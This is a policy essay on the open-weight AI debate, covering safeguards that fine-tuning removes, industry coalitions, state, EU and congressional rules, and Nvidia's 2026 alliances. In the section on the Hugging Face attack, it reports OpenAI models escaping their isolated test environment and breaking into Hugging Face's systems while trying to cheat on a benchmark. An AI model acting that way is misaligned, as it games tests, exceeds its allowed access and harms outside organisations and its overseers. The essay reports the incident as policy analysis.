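The closed side is right that current safeguards on open-weight models do not last. The evidence from gpt-oss supports this, and Tse and colleagues report that methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge often hide it without removing it. The claim that some model is too dangerous to release is harder to test. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, puzzles and simulated networks, and a high score does not show that a real attacker would succeed. Information about real misuse is scarce, partly because developers can't see what people do with downloaded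 models, so the lack of a known catastrophe involving an open-weight model is only weak evidence that such models are safe.

Supporters of open weights have good evidence for their claims about privacy and research. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and researchers need access to the weights for some kinds of safety work. OpenAI's study also supports the claim that one release added little risk, but it covers a single model in 2025 and does not show that open weights are safe in general.

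The claim that defenders gain more than attackers is still largely untested, and it may hold in some fields and not others. A model that finds software flaws could help defenders a lot because a company can repair a flaw within days of finding it, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A developer could reasonably release the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws and still strictly filter the biology data used to train it.

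Bengio and colleagues conclude that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the added risk if the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. They endorse neither a ban nor a right to publish, but think developers should assess every open-weight model before release, including what it could do with its safeguards removed. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss at considerable expense. A small developer might not be able to afford the same tests, and it is unclear who would be responsible if someone modified its model and used it to cause harm.

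## What have the coalitions asked of lawmakers?

Since 2024 the AI Alliance has asked lawmakers to leave developers free to publish model weights and not to hold them responsible for what others do with a downloaded model. The Frontier Model Forum, which says it does not lobby, has largely stayed out of these debates. Its six members have lobbied separately and often disagreed, with Anthropic generally the most willing to accept a binding law.

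### The Commerce Department's inquiry

In February 2024 the NTIA opened the public consultation on open weights that Biden's executive order had required. NTIA received 332 written comments.

Few companies wanted restrictions on open weights. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the AI Alliance asked for regulation based on independent research into marginal risk, weighed against the economic benefits of open models. IBM wanted the government to preserve and prioritize open development. Meta asked for common standards for assessing risk and said that widely available American models served the national interest. The data company Databricks went further and wanted developers to be free to publish weights even for frontier models.

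Google and Microsoft, two founders of the Frontier Model Forum, were nearly as supportive of open models. Google recommended a thorough assessment of benefits and risks but praised open models for helping smaller organisations compete. Microsoft asked for policies that would support a responsible open-source ecosystem.

OpenAI was more cautious. It defended both kinds of release in its comment, but described how it had recently cut off state-linked hackers, which it could do only because it ran the models itself. In an essay on testing published the same month, Anthropic argued that anyone publishing a model capable of serious misuse would have to make its safeguards survive fine-tuning, whereas a closed developer could rely on filters and customer checks. Anthropic did not call for a ban, but nobody has yet shown that the safeguards on a highly capable model can survive fine-tuning.

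The Commerce Department sided with the majority on 30 July 2024. Its report concluded that "the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" at that time, and should instead collect evidence so that it could respond quickly to specific risks. The AI Alliance welcomed the report and quoted both halves of the conclusion. It soon cited the finding in a comment on the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance about misuse.

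When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, the AI Alliance argued that the economy would gain most if open models were widely available. The Alliance, which had no working definition of "open" at its launch, now defined it as publicly available weights under a permissive licence for research and commercial use. It noted in a footnote that its comment did not necessarily reflect the views of any particular member. The final plan, published that July, encouraged open-source and open-weight AI.

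### Why SB 1047 troubled open developers

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was a much more serious threat. In its final form it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

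The care requirement extended to modified copies. If a stranger spent $50,000 training away a covered model's refusals, the original developer would still have been responsible for the altered copy, because the bill shifted responsibility to the person doing the fine-tuning only above $10 million. If the copy then helped someone attack a power grid, a court might ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent it. A closed developer could show the court its filters, its monitoring and the date it closed the attacker's account, while an open developer could point only to what it had done before the release.

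Fortune (2024) reported that opponents feared this kind of liability for models that customers deploy or modify. Wiener dismissed the criticism and called his proposal "a light touch, basic safety bill". He had a reasonable case, since a duty of care does not require developers to prevent every harm. A developer that tested its model before release by trying to make it dangerous, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, would have had evidence of care to show a court. But nobody could know in advance how much testing a judge would consider enough.

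The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had a different worry, about the shutdown requirement. Quoted by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, she thought people would hesitate to build on downloaded programs if they feared someone might delete them, and she warned that restrictions on open development would be a "death knell" for academic AI. By then, however, Wiener had amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. A university running downloaded weights on its own machines would not have lost them, so liability was the stronger objection to the final text.

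Nor would the bill have covered any leading open-weight model of the time. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Llama 3.1 was trained with less than 40% of the computation needed to reach California's threshold. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* opposed the bill. It conceded that no existing open model would be banned, but warned that the bill would gradually phase out open models near the frontier. That was plausible, since a model trained with three times as much computation as Llama 3.1 would have crossed the threshold.

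The AI Alliance objected to the bill in May 2024. That September it publicly backed a veto, arguing that the bill would burden open development and leave start-ups with less access to advanced models and more dependent on proprietary ones. Hugging Face, a founding member of the Alliance, took a softer line. In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the goal of responsible development but wanted changes to protect the open-source community.

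The Forum's members did not unite in support of the bill either. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that these vocal opponents had said little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers. OpenAI also opposed the bill, preferring federal rules. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted several, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it said it was not certain.

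Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles IBM's case for "precision regulation". But he did not base the veto on harm to open-weight developers, which was the Alliance's main argument against the bill.

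### New York's RAISE Act and California's second attempt

The Alliance's trade association explained the liability problem more fully in a letter of 10 June 2025 urging New York's legislative leaders to reject the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (AI Alliance, 2025). The act would also have required safety plans from developers of very large models. The association argued that a developer cannot foresee an indefinite range of uses, and that the people who deploy an open model control what happens to it. It predicted that open developers would respond by forbidding New York companies to use their models, leaving those companies to pay for a closed model or make do with an outdated one.

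The association also called the number of training operations a bad proxy for risk, and the evidence supports this. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open-weight models when it appeared in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of New York's threshold. The law would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, but it would have covered an equally capable model trained inefficiently enough to cross the threshold. An advantage of the threshold is that developers can calculate whether a model will cross it before training starts, which they can't do with a capability test.

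The letter was less convincing about transparency. The association dismissed the required safety plan as "busy work" that would do little or nothing for security. A published plan lets outsiders check whether a company tests for the dangers it claims to take seriously, and it costs little compared with training a frontier model. The association complained more fairly that the bill did not explain what would count as a good plan.

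Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53, which California had already passed. SB 53, Wiener's replacement for SB 1047, dropped the general duty to prevent critical harms and the shutdown requirement, and focused on disclosure. Developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report before releasing a new or modified frontier model. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

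Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that a framework must describe how the developer protects its unreleased weights. A company can therefore comply with this part of the law and still publish the weights later. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. An open-weight developer will probably learn of fewer incidents than a closed one, but the law does not require it to prevent misuse it cannot see.

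SB 53 was easier for the industry to accept than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead of a separate state system. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law a positive step. By October 2026 Illinois had a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

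American companies have continued to release open-weight models since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. This suggests that disclosure rules alone do not amount to the ban the association had feared in New York. The releases provide little evidence about what the liability in SB 1047 would have done.

### Europe's exemption and the code of practice

European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, days after the AI Alliance's launch. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models have four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about the architecture and use, is exempt only from the first two.

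The exemption has two limits. First, guidance that the European Commission published in July 2025 excludes licences that restrict who may use a model commercially. Meta's Llama licence does not appear to qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission. Second, models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption however permissive their licence is. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can contest the presumption. The largest version of Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above this threshold but below California's.

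Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including for hostile use, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not forbid them to publish the weights, but a developer that cannot reduce the risk enough might have to keep a model closed.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover general-purpose models broadly, and a third, on safety and security, covers systemic-risk models. To allow for open release, the code requires signatories to secure a model's weights only until they publish them, and it exempts from the security commitment any model weaker than one already available for download. This exemption is a form of the marginal-risk argument.

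Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for model developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission's list of signatories, published two weeks later, included Meta's five fellow members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), as well as IBM and the French open-weight developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the leading Chinese open-weight developers were not on the list.

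IBM and Meta, the AI Alliance's two founders, made opposite choices about the code. The size of their models may explain part of this. One of IBM's Granite models has 8 billion weights and trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations, a seventeenth of the European threshold. A company that makes models of this size would have to do little under the safety chapter. Meta had already crossed the threshold and was planning bigger models. But Mistral was also training large models and still signed, so an open-weight developer could evidently accept the code.

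IBM's signature was also somewhat at odds with the letter to New York, in which the Alliance's trade association had dismissed a state safety plan as busy work. Less than two months later, IBM and ServiceNow, both on the association's board, had agreed to a code with its own documentation duties. The European duties, however, were binding whether or not a company signed. Even so, the association objected to paperwork more strongly than some of its leading members did.

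The Act still applied to Meta after it refused to sign, and Meta would have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Act let the Commission enforce these duties with fines from August 2026.

### The Association's programme for 2026 and 2027

The AI Alliance's trade association now plans a more ambitious campaign than sending letters about individual bills. The AI Alliance tells potential members that "The other side is well-organized and well-funded", and that regulation could significantly block open-source models. Their dues will pay for four kinds of work through 2027:

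- a public campaign using press coverage, expert voices and statements that supporters can sign;
- articles that explain the main issues;
- briefings for Congress, the administration and federal agencies;
- a general policy framework for AI.

The association models the last item on the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton administration issued in 1997. Clinton's officials held that the private sector should lead the development of the internet, and that governments should avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary rules simple and predictable. A modern version would suit open-weight developers. The comparison is imperfect because a government that regretted regulating online shops lightly could add rules later, but it cannot recall published weights.

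The association does not identify the "other side". If it means people who want to ban open-weight models outright, few of the companies in this dispute belong to it. In July 2026 Nvidia organised a letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days later, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Anthropic did not sign but said it opposed a ban. If the phrase means supporters of stricter rules for frontier models, they are organised, but they do not have the most money.

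### Election spending

Most of the election money has gone through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but cannot give money to candidates. The main sums that had become public by February 2026 were:

| Main backers | Group | Amount | General aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | One light national framework instead of differing state laws |
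| Meta | Several super PACs for state elections | $65 million | Electing state politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Stronger safety rules and transparency |

Leading the Future and Meta's groups together had about nine and a half times as much money as Anthropic gave Public First. Public First hoped to raise at least $50 million from all donors. With $50 million, its opponents would still have had almost four times as much. The figures predate most of the 2026 campaign, so the final totals will differ.

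Political spending does not divide neatly between open and closed developers. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the strongest supporters of open models, backs the same super PAC as the president of a company that mostly sells closed ones. They agree about state regulation, whatever their views on open weights. IBM has long had a policy of not donating to parties or candidates, and the Alliance's programme includes no election spending.

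Ordinary lobbying also gives little support to the association's claim that its opponent is richer. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with roughly $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta lobbies on much besides AI, so the comparison exaggerates its advantage on this issue. Spending will probably keep growing. The newsletter Transformer expects the 2028 elections to attract far more AI money than the 2026 midterms did (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

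### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI before it and had passed none. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and others introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with requirements that depend on the developer's size.

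It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which included a concession useful to small open developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) explained in June that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to post summaries of their training data. That law has no size threshold, so it applies even to open-source developers too small to fall under any of the frontier rules.

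*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, describes the July version of FRONTIER. Any developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Larger companies would also need a safety framework and annual audits, and an outside body would continually assess about five of the largest. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident would cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

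The word "imminent" is a problem for open-weight models because the government can control them only before release, when any harm may be months away and depend on someone the developer doesn't know. By the time the danger is imminent, a suspension order could close the developer's download page and its own service, but it could not disable copies already downloaded. The reporting rules also fit open models poorly. Theft of weights would trigger a report, but public weights cannot be stolen, and it is unclear whether a dangerous copy on someone else's computer would count as a loss of control.

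The July version would also have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte formally joining her. Hashim and colleagues report that neither the new version nor its two rivals would override stronger state laws. An open-weight developer might therefore have to meet both federal and state requirements.

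The SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act are stricter. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of SAFE AI on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that developers should show they had "done their homework" before their systems went into wide use. The table lists the three bills' main controls, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, and their probable consequences for an open-weight release.

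| Bill | Main controls | Probable consequence for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent bodies evaluate models; Commerce can block dangerous ones; no binding federal safety standards | The fewest obstacles before release, but little that officials could do afterwards |
| MONITOR | Independent bodies evaluate models; developers need approval before release | Officials decide while they can still prevent a release; a refusal keeps the weights private |
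| SAFE AI | Government staff test models inside companies; models must meet federal standards; developers are liable for unintended actions that harm others | The strictest check before release, with possible liability for what downloaded copies do |

Of the three, MONITOR is closest to the licensing that supporters of open models had warned about in 2023, but it would give developers a definite answer before release. SAFE AI could bring back the main difficulty with SB 1047. If someone fine-tuned a downloaded model and the altered copy attacked another company's network, a court would have to decide whether the original developer was responsible. A clear rule holding whoever substantially changed the model responsible would remove much of the uncertainty, but victims would have nobody to sue if that person was anonymous. Most of SAFE AI's measures would not start for 18 months, so open developers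 would have time to publish more models first.

Closed developers have also made proposals. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. These figures are close to FRONTIER's, and the imminence test would have the same weakness for open weights. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER overall and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that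 Anthropic promised to revise the draft after similar criticism from safety advocates.

The leading labs have also asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring any lab that uses this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give each side something it wants, though a lab that valued its secrets more than the legal protection could decline. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a separate bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

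Neither the AI Alliance nor the Frontier Model Forum appears to have taken a public position on MONITOR or SAFE AI, which were only days old. Judging by its past letters, the Alliance would probably accept common testing standards more easily than MONITOR's approval requirement or SAFE AI's liability rules. Even if the Forum lobbied, it would struggle to speak for all its members, since Anthropic has been promoting its own bill and Meta has spent heavily to elect industry-friendly politicians.

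## How did the open-weight side regroup around Nvidia in 2026?

Nvidia, which had stayed out of the AI Alliance in 2023, became the main organiser of the open-weight side in 2026. In March it recruited eight AI developers to help build a shared model. In July, while officials in Washington were considering limits on Chinese models, it led an industry letter against restricting open weights and launched an alliance for open security tools. By December the US government had tightened Chinese companies' access to American chips, but Americans could still download and use Chinese models.

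### The Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March. Its first members were Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. Black Forest Labs is German, Mistral is French, Sarvam is Indian, and the other five are American. Only LangChain had been a founding member of the AI Alliance.

The coalition aims to build open models close to the frontier. Robin Rombach, the head of Black Forest Labs, said such coalitions let independent partners reach the scale they need. Nvidia and Mistral planned to train a base model together on Nvidia's cloud service. The other members would contribute data, tests and expertise to post-training, the later stage when developers teach a base model to follow instructions and use tools. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, offered test data and performance requirements from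 real use, and LangChain planned to work on agents that carry out long tasks. Nvidia would then publish the model and base its Nemotron 4 series on it. Members would also keep developing their own models.

This plan is much simpler than the AI Alliance's Project Tapestry, which tries to train one model on computers owned by many organisations. Nvidia and Mistral have no weights to merge and no slow participants to wait for. But the members depend on Nvidia, which supplies the computing power and puts its name on the model. In its announcement, Nvidia did not give the model's size, release date or licence terms, or promise to publish the training data.

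### Kimi K3 and the accusation of distillation

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The company acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but said K3 beat the other models tested, at a lower price. The release unsettled investors and led some policymakers to suggest a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

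Six days later Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, and had used advanced Nvidia servers, some possibly in Thailand. He did not explain how the government knew that Moonshot had distilled Fable.

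Anthropic had made a similar but more detailed accusation against Alibaba earlier in the year. It counted 28.8 million interactions with Claude from 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks, an average of about 27 per account per day. A busy programmer could easily match that rate, so a limit on each account would do little to stop this. The model's developer has to notice that thousands of apparently separate customers are behaving alike.

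China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation. It also called distillation widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been trained on his company's outputs. The accusation against Moonshot was plausible, but the public had little evidence to check it with.

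The White House avoided attacking open weights in general. Kratsios said legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open development, but objected to large-scale, covert copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models. The same article reported that British and American government evaluators had found K3's cyber skills well below those of other frontier models. This finding weakened the case for treating K3 itself as a security emergency.

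### The measures that officials considered

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks debating how far to intervene. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use.

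Tom's Hardware reports that officials revived two other shelved ideas after the new Chinese releases. One was a government advisory to discourage the use of Chinese models. The other was an executive order that would hold American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. Under such an order, a cloud company might drop a Chinese model to avoid being sued, even though hosting it would still be legal.

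David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, and Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser, opposed a ban. They argued that it would slow innovation and hand the market to the leading American labs. A source quoted in Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban: procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models.

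The blacklist was the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies generally need a licence to supply. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and many other companies to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

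### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter against restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) notes that open-source software now supports most of the internet, and argues that American leadership in AI will likewise depend on how widely people use the technology, not on one frontier model.

They say open weights would help because organisations could use advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task. They also cite stronger competition and customers' control over their own data.

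The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of released weights and can't easily trace modified versions. They reject a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, perhaps without outsiders noticing, so relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

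They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and to deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures. Kratsios had said something similar two days earlier. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot, although the debate about Chinese models was the reason for its timing.

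The comparison with open-source software is weaker for safety than for economics. A volunteer can find and correct a faulty line of code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights in the same way. The signatories also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but nobody can recall weights once they are released, so proof of harm might come too late. They did not say what evidence would be enough to justify a restriction.

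The letter had 25 signatories at first:

| Main activity | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Dell, Nvidia |
| Developing models, among other things | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Reflection |
| Sharing or comparing models | Arena, Hugging Face |
| Software and AI services | Box, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| Security and data analysis | CrowdStrike, Palantir |
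| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Nonprofit work and advocacy | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla |
| Mining | Mariana Minerals |

Six of these had been founding members of the AI Alliance: Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, the Linux Foundation, Meta and ServiceNow. None of the 25 was a university, whereas universities and their institutes had made up about a third of the Alliance's founders.

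Many early reports of who signed are now out of date. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend of 25–26 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had signed by 28 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), which counted more than 50 signatures. PPC Land reported 77. The copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including SpaceX and the chip makers AMD and Intel. By then every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Anthropic had signed.

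### Anthropic's reply and its critics

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not address the dangers that worried him most. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. It could do this with a secret model that no American company used. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights could increase that risk, but that legitimate American businesses were unlikely to be the attackers.

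He asked for three other measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other ways around the controls.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release, while weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

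Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about access and customers' control. He also agreed that open weights increase competition, at least for some uses. But he did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a weapon quickly but a defence could take years. He wanted to settle the question by testing each model.

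Mandatory testing could prevent some open releases without banning open weights altogether. A model might be safe enough behind a closed developer's filters and monitoring but too dangerous to release as open weights, so applying the same rule to both kinds of developer might stop only the open one. Amodei did not explain what should happen when a model failed a test, though he mentioned research on training methods that might make open weights safer. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and so would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

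Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, wrote that Amodei's reply had "subtly undermined" the letter by directing attention to other problems, and doubted that either Anthropic or the signatories were being fully candid about their business interests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. It wanted regulators to focus on a model's capabilities and risks rather than its openness alone. Amodei's testing proposal is compatible with that, so the disagreement is mainly about how strict the tests should be. In *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic's unusual positions had strained its relationships with developers, policymakers and partners.

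### The attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights argued that open models help defenders, and they had a recent example. Earlier in July, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack with commercial closed models, but they refused on security grounds. Its staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They ran it on their own machines, analysed more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*.

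This incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model whose refusals they can control. Records of an attack contain much of the information an attacker would want, so a closed model may be unable to distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. But the incident does not show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker could run GLM-5.2 too. A closed developer could also avoid the problem by approving defenders in advance and giving them a version that refuses less.

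The incident was awkward for officials who wanted to use the Entity List against Chinese models. Zhipu was already on the list, but Hugging Face, an American company, still ran its weights. The list mainly controls what Americans supply to a foreign company, and Zhipu's weights were already public.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, the day of Amodei's reply. The group aims to develop and share open tools that protect software and AI agents, a narrower purpose than that of IBM and Meta's AI Alliance, which is a separate organisation. Nvidia said that the world needs both closed and open models, but that defenders must be able to inspect, adapt and run some of their tools themselves.

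More than 25 companies joined at the start, and Nvidia's list later grew to about 120 organisations. They include security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as well as Cisco, Hugging Face, IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Visa. Amazon and Microsoft are the only Frontier Model Forum members on the list. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are absent, although all but Anthropic signed the July letter. Zhipu is also absent, even though Nvidia used the rescue with GLM-5.2 as its main argument for the new alliance.

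Nvidia's announcement described tools from several members:

| Contributor | Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | NOOA | A research framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit |
| HPE | Work on SPIFFE/SPIRE | Gives programs and agents a verifiable identity, so that only authorised ones can communicate |
| Hugging Face | Safetensors | Stores weights in a file that cannot run hidden code when someone loads it |
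| IBM and Red Hat | Lightwell | Supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software |
| Microsoft | MDASH | Uses several AI agents to find software flaws and prove that they are exploitable |
| SpaceXAI | Grok Build | An AI coding agent with published source code |

Most of these tools concern the software around a model. An agent needs permissions, logs and a harness, the program that gives it information and carries out its actions. A company could, for example, let an agent read one folder but not delete anything, which would limit the damage if its model misbehaved. These controls protect organisations that use them but do not restrain an attacker who runs the same model without them.

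It isn't clear how much of this work the new alliance caused. Hugging Face had offered Safetensors to a different organisation, the PyTorch Foundation, and HPE was contributing to an existing identity standard. It's also unclear how much of the work in the AI Alliance's project lists happened because of the AI Alliance.

The launch announcement set out no charter, governing board, budget or duties for members, so it was hard to tell whether a company on the list had promised to do anything. The alliance has since become a project of the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts many large open-source projects. Companies, researchers and government partners can apply to join, and the alliance publishes proposals for comment.

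One of these proposals is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes as a confidential system for collecting and analysing AI incidents and near misses. For example, if a company's agent deleted customer records because it misread an instruction hidden in an email, the company would report the failure and SAFE would warn others who might be affected. If similar failures kept happening, SAFE would develop and publish a shared safeguard. The proposal is still open for comment. It will depend on companies being willing to report embarrassing failures, some of which could expose them to lawsuits.

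Closed developers have tried to help defenders by restricting who can use their strongest models. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing to find and repair software flaws. The developer keeps control of the model, but it also decides who counts as a legitimate defender, and may exclude a small company or a foreign hospital. Open tools are available to those organisations, but also to attackers.

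The main advantage of restricted access is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get a similar model. In this case they may have had only about five months. An American frontier developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September and found that it could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. If open-weight models keep catching up this quickly, a restricted programme will mainly help organisations that can repair their systems within a few months.

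### What Washington had decided by December

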